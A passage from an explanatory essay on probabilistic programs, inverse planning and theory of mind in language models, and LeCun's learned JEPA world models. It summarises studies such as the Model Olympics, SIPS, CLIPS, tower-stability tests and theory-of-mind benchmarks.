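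Over a long tournament, nearly all the weight ends up on a few lucky runs. Sequential Monte Carlo avoids this by taking the observations one at a time. It might start with 1,000 runs, with Sam strong in about 500 of them. After the first match, it weights each run and draws 1,000 new runs from the old ones in proportion to the weights, so that good explanations are copied and bad ones are dropped. Sam is now strong in about 710 runs. If Sam then beats Kay, a newcomer, each run draws values for Kay and for both athletes' efforts, and the sampler repeats the weighting and copying. Sam is then strong in about 857 runs, which gives a probability of 0.86. Repeated copying eventually fills the pool with near-duplicates, so many versions also make small random changes to each run.

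Vikash Mansinghka's Probabilistic Computing Project at MIT works on making such methods fast and reusable. He helped design Church, an early general-purpose language for probabilistic programs. His group later built Gen, which lets programmers write their own sampling strategies, including ones guided by neural networks. Explicit models need this kind of work to be practical, because even a program with sensible assumptions is of little use if it takes hours to produce an answer.

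### From sentences to programs

In a 2023 paper, Wong and colleagues propose rational meaning construction, a way to connect language to probabilistic programs. A language model translates each statement into an "observe" line and each question into an "ask" line, and the program does the reasoning. They demonstrated it with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and a tug-of-war program they had written in Church. Each player in the program had a level of laziness and a strength drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20.

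In the story, Josh beats Lio, then Alex, then both of them together. The program ran 1,000 simulations that fitted these results and estimated Josh's strength at a little less than one standard deviation above average. It gave a newcomer, Gabe, a 23.9 per cent chance of beating him. After Gabe won, the program raised its estimate of Gabe's strength modestly if the story described Josh as often lazy, and much more if the story described Josh as rarely lazy.

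The translation involves judgment. Codex turned "pretty strong" into a strength above 60 and "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9. These thresholds are arbitrary, but anyone can see and change them. Codex also left out the suggestion in "even working as a team" that Lio and Alex had coordinated well, because the program had no variable for teamwork.

Tenenbaum and his colleagues used the same approach in their follow-up to the block study. Because a vague phrase fits many tables, they had the language model write several programs for each description, ran each program a few times and averaged the results.

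### Writing a model for each situation

A fixed program can't account for a pulled muscle or an energy drink unless its author thought of them. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, try to remove this limit. Ideally, a reasoner would compute P(A | τ, K), the probability of an answer A given the problem τ and everything the reasoner knows, K. That would take far too much computation, and most of K is irrelevant to any one problem. The researchers suggest that people instead build a small temporary model M of only what seems relevant, and compute P(A | M). They call a system that works this way a model synthesis architecture. Theirs has four stages, and the first three use Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with public weights.

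In the first stage, the language model parses the text. It turns "In the first race, Fey and Ollie lost to Lane and Jamie" into a line of code recording that one team lost to another in race 1, and it turns a question about Fey's effort into a request for a variable called something like "effort level in race". At this point, names like this one have no definitions.

Next the language model writes down relevant knowledge in English. Given that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match, it might write that such injuries are rare, weaken a person's pull and affect later matches rather than earlier ones. It also lists which variables depend on which. The system generates eight versions of these notes, has the language model score them and keeps the best.

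The third stage turns the notes into a short probabilistic program that defines every name the parse left undefined. In one such program, an athlete has a 5 per cent chance of straining a muscle in any match and afterwards pulls at 70 per cent of normal strength. The system accepts the program if it runs and returns answers.

Finally, the system runs inference in the program by rejection sampling. It collected 1,000 samples for most problems, but only 500 for those with unusual events, because so few runs matched the story.

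The main idea is to divide the work between the language model and the program. The language model decides what is relevant, a problem that has troubled AI since its early decades, when researchers called a version of it the frame problem. Language models trained on huge amounts of text do this well. Once the program is written, every answer comes from the same assumptions, which keeps the answers consistent. Tenenbaum hopes that much smaller language models will be able to do the translating, since they would no longer have to reason. But a model trained on more text has an obvious advantage in recalling what might matter in an arbitrary situation.

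### The Model Olympics

Wong and colleagues tested the system on short stories about fictional athletes in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, a set they named the Model Olympics. Each story gave some results and came with eight questions: three about lasting strength, three about effort or shooting accuracy in a particular round, and two about future matches. Participants answered each question by clicking five times on a scale, and they could bunch the clicks together if they were sure or spread them out if they weren't.

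In the first experiment, the stories explained in detail how strength and effort determine the result. In the second, they only named the relevant factors. Each of these experiments used 18 stories and had about 80 participants. For the third, the researchers asked 20 people to act as sports commentators and add a detail that would change their own predictions. One wrote that Ness had just taken an energy drink, and another that Kay could barely stay awake. A different group of 20 people then judged nine stories that included such details.

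The researchers compared the system with Llama-3.1-70B on its own, once answering directly and once reasoning in writing first. In the first two experiments, they also compared it with programs they had written by hand for each sport. The synthesized programs generally agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. Llama alone did worse overall, although it matched people about as well as the full system did in the biathlon. The gap between Llama and the system was widest in the third experiment. The hand-written programs could not be used there because none had a variable for energy drinks.

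Llama's typical mistake was to give too much weight to surprising results. In one canoeing story, athlete A's teams usually beat athlete C's but lost once. People concluded that C was rather weak, but Llama rated C as particularly strong and predicted that C's team would win the next race. A program that allows for off days avoids this mistake because a single bad race is a plausible explanation for the loss.

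The full system's prompts included worked examples from the other two sports and one or two more scenarios, each with a complete hand-written program. Llama on its own received only the instructions that participants had seen. Some of the gap may therefore come from the examples rather than from running a program.

The third experiment was also more restricted than it sounds, because the researchers kept only nine of the commentators' 81 remarks. They dropped remarks that had failed to change the commentator's own prediction in the requested direction, and favored remarks about a single athlete over those about general conditions such as rain. They also removed a fourth sport, synchronized diving, from the first two experiments because participants seemed confused by it and gave very inconsistent answers.

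The system's answers also varied too little. People's answers about canoeing changed noticeably between the detailed and vague versions of the stories, presumably because people filled the gaps in different ways. The system's answers barely changed, apparently because it produced much the same program each time. Wong and colleagues report R² values from 0.76 to 1.0 between its two sets of answers, where R² is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for.

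Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the reasoning models of 2026. Wong and colleagues expected leading reasoning models to do better on these stories, but also to write better programs, and left open which effect would be larger. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) partly answers this by comparing reasoning models with people on 210 everyday inferences, each judged by at least 25 people. The models' answers differed from people's and varied much less. So reasoning at length has not made these models judge likelihoods as people do, though the study didn't test whether adding a program would.

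### Judging towers from photographs

Tenenbaum's main evidence against relying on networks alone comes from intuitive physics. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023; journal version January 2025) tested five models on photographs of towers of two to four wooden blocks. The two strongest, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3, could mostly name the colors of the blocks from top to bottom. But GPT-4V was only slightly better than chance at judging whether a tower was stable, and no other model was significantly better than chance.

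Another task used pictures of larger towers and asked how many blocks would fall if someone removed a particular one. GPT-4V and Fuyu, a much smaller model, came close to human performance on this task. But when the researchers asked how responsible a block was for keeping the others up, every model except GPT-4V gave the same rating for every picture where it could answer the question.

Tenenbaum contrasts these results with the block simulator, which he says predicts people's judgments more accurately than AI systems yet can. But the researchers gave the simulator the layout of each scene, while the networks had to work it out from photographs, so part of the networks' difficulty may be in locating the blocks precisely.

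In a follow-up, *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice would help. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 computer-generated images of towers. One version learned by trial and error, with a reward that depended on how stable the result was, and another learned from correct answers. On new images of the same kind, these versions judged stability correctly 94 and 97 per cent of the time, respectively. On 100 photographs of real towers, they scored 60 and 59 per cent, below the human average of about 66 per cent in the earlier study.

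Transfer between closely related tasks was even worse. Some versions learned how far to move a misplaced block sideways so that it sat squarely on top of a tower, and earned the maximum reward of 20. When the researchers put the block on the floor beside the tower and asked for the same sideways movement over a longer distance, the average reward fell to slightly below zero. This fits Tenenbaum's prediction that networks learn shortcuts that fail when the situation changes. But the models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters in the main experiments, and Schulze Buschoff and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights. They leave open whether larger models with more varied training would do better.

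Some newer models clearly do better on related problems, as the best language model's scores on the near-identical scenes of *The Flip Test* show. Those scores can't be compared directly with the ones for the wooden towers because the tasks differ, but they make it risky to treat GPT-4V's failures as a permanent limit of networks. That model's gain from measuring the images with code also supports combining networks with explicit calculation.

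Tenenbaum's other evidence is language models' uneven performance. OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1 per cent of American high-school students on a hard mathematics contest, the AIME, but couldn't play tic-tac-toe properly. A year later, in December 2025, GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75 per cent on a contest for third and fourth graders. A person with a perfect AIME score would hardly ever do that badly on the children's contest. However, contests for young children often rely on pictures, so the low score may reflect trouble with seeing more than with reasoning. Language models' weaknesses also don't by themselves show that explicit models would do better, and finding out would require testing both on the same tasks.

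### What agreement with people can prove

Most of the evidence for explicit models measures how closely they match human judgments. That is the right test for a theory of the mind, but it can be misleading for an AI system because people are often wrong. People judged only about two out of three photographed towers correctly, and a system that imitated them perfectly would make the same mistakes. In the Model Olympics, Fey has no true strength to check against, so the experiment can show that a system reasons as people do, but not that it would pick the winner of a real race. Wong and colleagues list accuracy against the truth as a test for future versions. Agreement with human judgments is more relevant when the task is to predict people.

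Who chose the tasks also matters. Tenenbaum acknowledges that cognitive scientists originally designed the tasks in the tower study to test Bayesian models. Such tasks tend to have a few clear causes and require a numerical answer, which suits a short program. In much of what people reason about, such as a quarrel between neighbors, the variables are harder to identify, and a program that omits an important one will be consistently wrong.

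The most serious difficulty, which Tenenbaum concedes, is that scientists still write part of the models by hand. Nobody writes programs into a child's head, so an account of human thinking has to explain where the programs come from, and a general AI system would have to produce them for itself. He presents the model synthesis architecture as a first attempt at this. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) extends the idea from understanding one situation to learning over time. In this approach, language models work with hypotheses written in English or code, Bayesian updating tracks how probable each one is, and the system chooses experiments that will help distinguish them.

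The 2025 prototype needed help with basic concepts. Given a remark such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4", it often failed to apply the injury only to the later matches. To fix this, the researchers had to supply code for "before" and "after" and an example of how to use it. The system recombined the concepts in its examples well but had difficulty producing new ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that larger language models, or ones trained specifically to write such programs, might do better. If so, progress on explicit models would depend partly on scaling.

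## Models of people: inferring goals and beliefs

Someone laying a dinner table puts out three plates and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" A good assistant brings three of each. The request doesn't mention a number, so the assistant has to work it out from what the person is trying to do.

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, call a system that can do this a thought partner. They want it to understand its user's goals, plans, mistaken beliefs and limited time and attention. The user should be able to understand it in turn, and both should work from an accurate, shared picture of the task. A programming assistant, for example, needs to know the programming language, what the programmer is trying to build and which parts she hasn't understood. A medical assistant needs a model of both the underlying biology and the doctor.

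Collins and colleagues accept that training on human text and feedback produces systems that mimic people well. They doubt that these systems reason reliably about the world or other minds, and would rather build in explicit models of both. Their paper is a proposal, so the evidence for it must come from systems that other researchers have built and tested.

### From actions to goals

Planning starts with a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goals would make them sensible. By Bayes' rule,

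P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

where P(goal) is the probability of the goal before anyone has moved. The other factor requires a theory of how people choose. In the most common one, a person with a given goal picks each action with a probability proportional to

exp(b × value of the action)

An action has a higher value if it leads to the goal with less effort. The number b measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At b = 0 the choice is random, and at very large values the person almost never makes a mistake. In between, the person often makes small mistakes but rarely makes large ones.

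Suppose a walker comes to a corner. If she turns left, she will have 3 steps left to the library, and if she turns right, 5. For the café it is the other way round. Let the value of a turn be minus the number of steps that remain, and let b = 1. Then

P(left | library) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.88

P(left | café) = e⁻⁵ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.12

She turns left. If the two destinations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she is going to the library is now 0.88. This probability depends on b, and would be 0.73 for a more careless walker with b = 0.5 and 0.98 for one with b = 2.

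We can use her words in the same way. If she then says something that a person going to the library would be three times as likely to say, the odds in favor of the library rise from 7.4 to 1 to about 22 to 1, a probability of 0.96. This assumes that her turn and her remark are independent given her goal.

### When the walker is wrong

The calculation also assumed that the walker knows where the library is. Suppose the library has just moved from beside the café, on the right, to a building on the left, and half of its visitors don't know. The walker passes three corners, each with the same two-step difference between the routes, and turns right every time. Then she makes a remark that a library visitor is three times as likely to make as a café visitor.

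One model of her assumes that she knows the facts. A second allows for the possibility that she thinks the library is still in the old building. They assign these probabilities to the café:

| After | Model with true beliefs only | Model that allows a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| First right turn | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Second right turn | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Third right turn | 0.998 | 0.67 |
| The remark | 0.993 | 0.40 |

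The second model predicts the same walk whether the person is going to the old library or the café, so further turns hardly change its estimate. The remark then makes the library the more likely goal. Given that goal, the model puts the probability that she has the wrong address above 99 per cent, and an assistant that used it could tell her about the move. In the first model, each turn raises the probability of the café. More data doesn't make that model more accurate, because its hypotheses don't include the true explanation.

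A model that allows for false beliefs has to evaluate every combination of a goal and a belief. It also has to represent what the person can see, since seeing the new building would correct her mistake.

### Plans that run out

The rule with exp(b × value) assumes that a person has worked out the best route but occasionally fails to take it. Many real errors come instead from not thinking far enough ahead. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who developed several of these methods as a doctoral student at MIT, often studies such errors with a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. A player walks through a maze to reach a particular gem, collecting keys that each open one door. In one game, the player uses a key to get closer to the blue gem without noticing that reaching it takes two other keys. The player can no longer reach the gem, but anyone watching can tell which one the player wanted.

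*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes a player who does a limited amount of search, carries out the partial plan that looks best, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The amount of search varies at random but is usually moderate and rarely very large.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) infers a person's goal by applying sequential Monte Carlo to hypotheses that each consist of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After every observed move, it extends only the plans that have run out. It can also bring back a goal that it dropped too early. Older methods had to compute the best action for every goal in advance, in every situation that might arise, whereas SIPS plans only as far as the person seems to have planned.

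Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with one of these older methods, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, on four tasks. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the moves, and its average computing time per move.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS correct | Older method correct | SIPS, seconds | Older method, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: take a passenger somewhere | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
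| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Block Words: spell a word in blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Intrusion Detection: attack servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

The older method did no better than chance on two of the four tasks because they have too many possible states for its computation to finish. When the researchers told it in advance which states would come up, it beat SIPS on all four, so the table mostly measures efficiency. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten games, most of them with detours or failed plans. SIPS's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average of their judgments, while the older method's correlated at only 0.51, even with the states given in advance.

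SIPS also worked on games played by five volunteers, whose planning was not programmed, ranking the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73 per cent in Block Words. But it chose from a short list of possible goals, and people's goals vary widely. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a version that proposes goals as it observes actions. When someone puts the letter i on top of n, for instance, it adds "pink" as a possible goal. In the 2025 thesis *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Zhi-Xuan reported that SIPS could handle hundreds of goals faster than real time.

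### Following ambiguous instructions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) extended the method to speech. Its system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a plan for both partners in mind, carries out her own part, and may mention a few important steps aloud. For each possible plan, CLIPS lists the commands she might give, and a language model estimates how likely she would be to phrase each one in the words she used. CLIPS combines these likelihoods with the evidence from her movements, just as the remark was combined with the turn in the walker example. It then picks the action that minimizes her expected effort across all the goals she might have.

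An assistant must not treat its own behavior as evidence of a person's goal. If it has stood still so far and assumes this was part of her plan, it will conclude that her goal requires no help. CLIPS therefore updates its estimates of her goal using only her actions and words.

The researchers wrote 30 problems in a two-player version of Doors, Keys & Gems and 25 in a simulated household, with tasks such as setting the table. In one maze, the player asks for a red key. There are three red keys, but only one fits the route she has started on. A hundred people each judged 15 of the maze problems.

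With four gems to choose from, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for people and 0.29 for GPT-4V, which did hardly better than guessing. A version of CLIPS that used only the words averaged 0.55 and one that used only the movements averaged 0.31, so neither was enough alone. CLIPS chose 97 per cent of the useful forms of help, compared with 85 per cent for people and 37 per cent for GPT-4V. In the household setting, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the version that used only the words.

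These conditions suited CLIPS. The program received an exact description of the maze, while GPT-4V had to read it from a picture. To measure how much time the help saved, the researchers used a simulated person who followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do. GPT-4V is also three years old. Comparing CLIPS with versions of itself that leave out the person's words or movements is more informative, because it shows the benefit of combining both in one model of the person.

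### Sentences about what someone believes

People also describe each other's beliefs, for example by saying of a player in a game, "She thinks the key might be in box 2". *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of how people judge whether such sentences are true. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, translates the sentence into a formula about probabilities. "Believes" means that the player gives something a probability of at least 0.75, "might" at least 0.20 and "must" at least 0.95. The program infers the player's goal and beliefs from her movements by inverse planning, then calculates how well the evidence supports the formula.

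In the experiment, animations showed a player looking for keys hidden in boxes. A group of 42 people watched them and wrote sentences about what the player believed at the start and at the end. Two other groups, totaling 198 people, rated how likely a selection of these sentences was. If the player walks away from box 3, people find it fairly likely that she believes the box is empty. When she opens box 2, finds nothing and heads back towards box 3, both people's ratings and the model's estimates of that likelihood fall.

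Over 20 scenarios, the model's scores correlated at 0.76 with people's ratings. The best result for GPT-4o was 0.52, although its prompt included a written account of the important events and people's ratings of the other sentences about the same scene. GPT-4o often gave high ratings to claims that people thought improbable, apparently because it gave too little weight to evidence against them. Ying and colleagues fitted their model's probability thresholds to the same ratings they used for the test, which gives it some advantage, but they report that it stayed ahead even with deliberately bad settings.

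When a cut-down version of the program assumed that the player knew where every key was, the correlation with people fell to 0.10. A version that allowed false beliefs but no planning ahead reached 0.40. A probabilistic program with the wrong assumptions about people can therefore do far worse than a language model with no explicit assumptions.

The program checks every combination of goal, starting situation and initial belief. With two or three boxes, there are up to several thousand combinations, and checking them takes up to 20 seconds per move. Ying and colleagues say that this method doesn't scale easily to larger sets of beliefs.

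### What language models can do

Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and goals theory of mind. They often test it in children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer "in the basket", the child has to distinguish where Sally believes the marble is from where it is.

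*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 solved about as many stories of this kind as six-year-old children do. For the study, the psychologist Michal Kosinski had 40 new stories written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. Tomer Ullman, one of the researchers behind the idea of "start-up software" in children, was not persuaded. In a familiar version of the test, a bag labeled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and a person who reads the label comes to a false conclusion. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate.

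Reasoning models make fewer of these mistakes. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, a Claude model, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on standard stories and on new ones with alterations like Ullman's. The models were nearly perfect on the standard stories and on most of the altered ones, but did poorly on two alterations. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent container, and the others got none. In the second alteration, a character leaves a flower on a chest rather than in it, and someone moves it while he is at school. He should see its new position as soon as he comes back, but every model predicted that he would look for it at the chest. Claude's reasoning described the story as a classic false-belief task.

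De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble picturing the scene. Another possible explanation is that the models match the story to a familiar template. The study used only two stories for each alteration, too few to tell which explanation is right. An explicit model in which people notice whatever is in plain view would avoid the error, as long as the language model that translated the story didn't overlook the word "on".

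Answering questions about a story is also different from using the answers, and some newer tests require models to act. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play two games against computer opponents designed to anticipate their choices. In the first, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, also about the human level, when it was prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. The second game was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which some opponents thought further ahead than others and the player had to adapt. GPT-5 did better than people in this game. People had only three or four seconds for each choice, so they may have played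 below their best.

Results from a coordination game are more mixed. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) gave two copies of a model different professions and asked them to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. When only one player knows the other's profession, that player should pick the word that suits the other's profession, because the other player doesn't know theirs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost every time. Most of the other 13 models succeeded in only 20 to 30 per cent of these games, often because the better-informed player failed to account for how little the other knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble when neither player knew the other's profession, unless its prompt told it to consider the other player's knowledge. Most of the weaker models were small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the scenarios.

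There is some evidence that scaling helps. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a 2026 study of how networks represent beliefs, cites a finding that among 41 models with public weights, larger ones respond more to what a character in a story is likely to know. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study that found latent models of belief inside two 7-billion-parameter models. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal numbers could separately identify what the main character believed and what was true.

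### Where the errors come from

A language model may answer a question about someone's beliefs incorrectly because it lost track of events rather than because it misunderstands minds. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to separate these two causes. They wrote a small set of rules for actions such as opening a cupboard, leaving a room or telling someone something. A language model translates the story into these actions, and an ordinary program carries them out, recording where everything is and who has seen or heard what. The language model is then given this record and answers the question.

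The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests: one about a person's movements around a home, one about several people who act and talk, and one about conversations in which some people miss part of what is said. "Alone" means the language model reasoned in writing without the record.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with record | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with record | People |
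|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements at home (MMToM-QA) | 61.4 | 88.3 | 69.4 | 90.9 | 82.5 |
| Actions and talk (MuMa-ToM) | 41.8 | 88.8 | 58.6 | 88.6 | 93.5 |
| Missed conversation (FanToM) | 45.3 | 78.5 | 40.5 | 79.3 | 87.5 |

The gains are large, and the newer model benefited about as much as the older one. They also suggest that only part of the model of people has to be explicit. The record covers the world and each person's access to it, but it contains no theory of how people choose, so the language model supplied that part itself. On the first test, Claude already answered 93 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly without the record. Its improvement came from questions about goals, where its accuracy rose from 52 to 89 per cent.

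Four earlier systems that combined language models with explicit hypotheses about people's minds scored between 55 and 83 per cent on the same test. The ranking is uncertain because the figures come from different papers and some were obtained with different language models. Still, these results are clearer evidence for an explicit model of events than for an explicit model of minds.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness by asking models to write out every relevant belief of every character in 895 short stories. The best model reached 62 per cent on a score that penalizes both missing and invented beliefs. When models were given the beliefs and asked to classify them, the best accuracy was 86 per cent. Models had particular difficulty identifying who had access to which information. But another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference answers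 after the researchers had checked its work on 21 stories, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

### Predicting choices without a theory

Centaur learns to predict people's choices from data instead of using inverse planning. Its developers, led by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, collected the choices of more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote them out as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, the language model that Wong and colleagues used to write programs about athletes, to predict each next choice. In results they published in 2025, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialized models in almost all of the experiments.

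According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical paper, Centaur's developers regard it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, partly because its internal representations came to resemble human ones more closely during training. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) rejects the claim and describes Centaur as a model of behavior "*sans* cognition". Its main objection is that Centaur doesn't specify a mechanism by which people arrive at their choices. The same training could fit any sequence of behavior, including that of nonhuman things that don't think, so a good fit doesn't show that the network works as a mind does.

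The missing mechanism matters little to someone who wants to predict choices in familiar experiments. Theorists can also use Centaur as a benchmark to estimate how much of people's behavior their own models leave unexplained. The missing mechanism is a more practical problem for an assistant. A perfect predictor of the walker's movements would predict that she turns right at every corner. Helping her requires knowing that she wants the library and has the address wrong, and predictions of her turns don't contain that information. Fine-tuning on choices may well create latent representations of goals and beliefs, but someone would have to find them and verify what they represent.

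### People who are not nearly rational

The most serious objection to inverse planning is that people don't behave like planners with a little noise added. Their mistakes can be systematic, as when someone who wants to save money spends it every weekend. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which presents another inverse planning system, acknowledges that the usual choice rule covers only unsystematic departures from the best action. A model using this rule would infer that the weekend spender doesn't care much about saving.

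More observations can't always correct this either. In the walker example, setting b to −1 describes a person who tends to choose the worse option. If she wants to go to the café, she turns left with probability 0.88, exactly like a sensible person who wants the library, so no number of observed walks can tell the two apart. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally that behavior alone doesn't determine both what a person wants and how she departs from rationality, and that a preference for simple explanations doesn't fix the problem. Every model of people therefore depends on assumptions about how they go wrong, including latent models, where the assumptions are harder to find.

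One reply is to make those assumptions more realistic. SIPS replaces random slips with limited planning, and in the pilot study this brought its judgments much closer to people's. Collins and colleagues generalize the idea, suggesting that many biases be treated as sensible uses of limited time, memory and attention. This explains errors that come from thinking too little, but it is less obviously right for addiction or wishful thinking. It can also become too flexible, because a researcher who may choose any limit after seeing the behavior can make almost anything look reasonable. The model then fits the behavior without explaining it, which is also the complaint about Centaur.

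A second reply is that nobody has to settle on a single human model. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) compares a theory of mind to a programming language. Its language, memo, has built-in words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses", which a programmer can combine to describe any number of people who reason about one another. A different version of the language could represent the theory of a three-year-old who doesn't yet understand false beliefs. This makes it easier to write and compare rival models of the same person, though it doesn't determine which model is true.

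The third reply is to have a language model write a human model for each situation, as the model synthesis architecture did for athletes. Internet text describes many people who procrastinate or are too proud to ask for directions, so a language model has plenty of material for proposing ways someone might go wrong. AutoToM, one of the earlier systems that Yi and colleagues list, builds and revises its model of a person in roughly this way. It scored 83.0 per cent on the test about movements at home, where people scored 82.5. But writing the rules remains harder than using them. When Yi and colleagues had GPT-4o invent the rules for actions instead of supplying their own, the score on that test fell from 88.3 to 74.9 per cent, and those rules covered household actions and conversations, not human weaknesses.

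A system that writes its own human models also needs to notice when one is wrong. If a person's actions are improbable under every goal the system has considered, its model is missing something. But the system wouldn't detect its mistake about the walker on her way to the old library, because going to the café would also explain each of her turns. Asking her would reveal where she is going, but CLIPS can't yet ask clarifying questions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list as future work. To choose a good question, the assistant would have to plan over its own uncertainty and work out which answer would most change what it should do.

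## The case for world models learned by neural networks

The assistants in Doors, Keys & Gems could plan because a programmer had listed everything in the maze and what each action does. Nobody can write such a list for a kitchen, where a wet cloth or the weight of a full pan may affect a robot's task. Yann LeCun concludes that a machine needs a world model to plan, but that a neural network should learn the model's variables. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start AMI Labs.

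### Text, pixels and actions

His argument begins with how much a child sees. In talks, he often estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, and a person would need several hundred thousand years to read that text. At a conference in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

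Bytes are a crude measure, though, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical while text is already condensed. Children born blind also learn about objects and causes from far fewer bytes. LeCun replies that repetition helps, because a learner can only pick up what recurs. His argument is stronger as a point about content, since people rarely write down what everyone can see, such as how a cloth folds when someone lifts one corner.

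Even if video holds this knowledge, LeCun thinks it wastes effort to train a network to predict the next frame, as language models predict the next token. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list all possible next frames, and much of any frame is unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field, where a network that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every blade of grass. AMI Labs makes the same point about noisy sensors in general and wants models that ignore unpredictable details.

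A network trained only on observations, without actions, can't help an agent choose what to do. In a podcast interview quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), LeCun says a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". He had already designed a machine around this idea in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). Its world model predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, a cost module scores the predicted states, and an actor module searches for the sequence with the lowest cost.

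### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's proposed world model is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. "Embedding" is another word for an encoding, the list of numbers into which a network turns an image. Take a video of the table of blocks in which a robot arm gives the table a push. Training repeats four steps:

1. An encoder turns the present frame into an encoding, zₜ.
2. The encoder, or a copy of it, turns the next frame into zₜ₊₁.
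3. A second network, the predictor, takes zₜ and the action aₜ and outputs a guess at zₜ₊₁.
4. Training adjusts both networks to shrink the distance between the guess and the real encoding:

‖ predictor(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁ ‖²

The system never generates an image, so the encoder can leave out details. Suppose a lamp over the table flickers at random between bright and dim. If the encoding records this as +1 or −1, the predictor's best guess is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 on every frame. The encoder can remove that error by leaving out the lamp, and it can still include the blocks because they move predictably.

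An encoder can also bring the error to zero by leaving out everything. If it gives every image the same numbers, the predictor only has to repeat them. Researchers call this collapse, and a collapsed model is useless because it can't tell a standing tower from a fallen one.

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group built at Meta, avoids collapse by taking its targets from a second encoder, whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the first one's. Training never adjusts the targets directly to make them easier to predict. The constant solution still exists, but in practice training doesn't converge to it.

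*LeWorldModel* (2026) instead uses a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the encodings of different images toward a bell-shaped spread that is the same in every direction. Identical encodings have no spread, so their penalty is large. Trained with only this penalty and the prediction error, a model with just 15 million parameters learned directly from pixels. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks.

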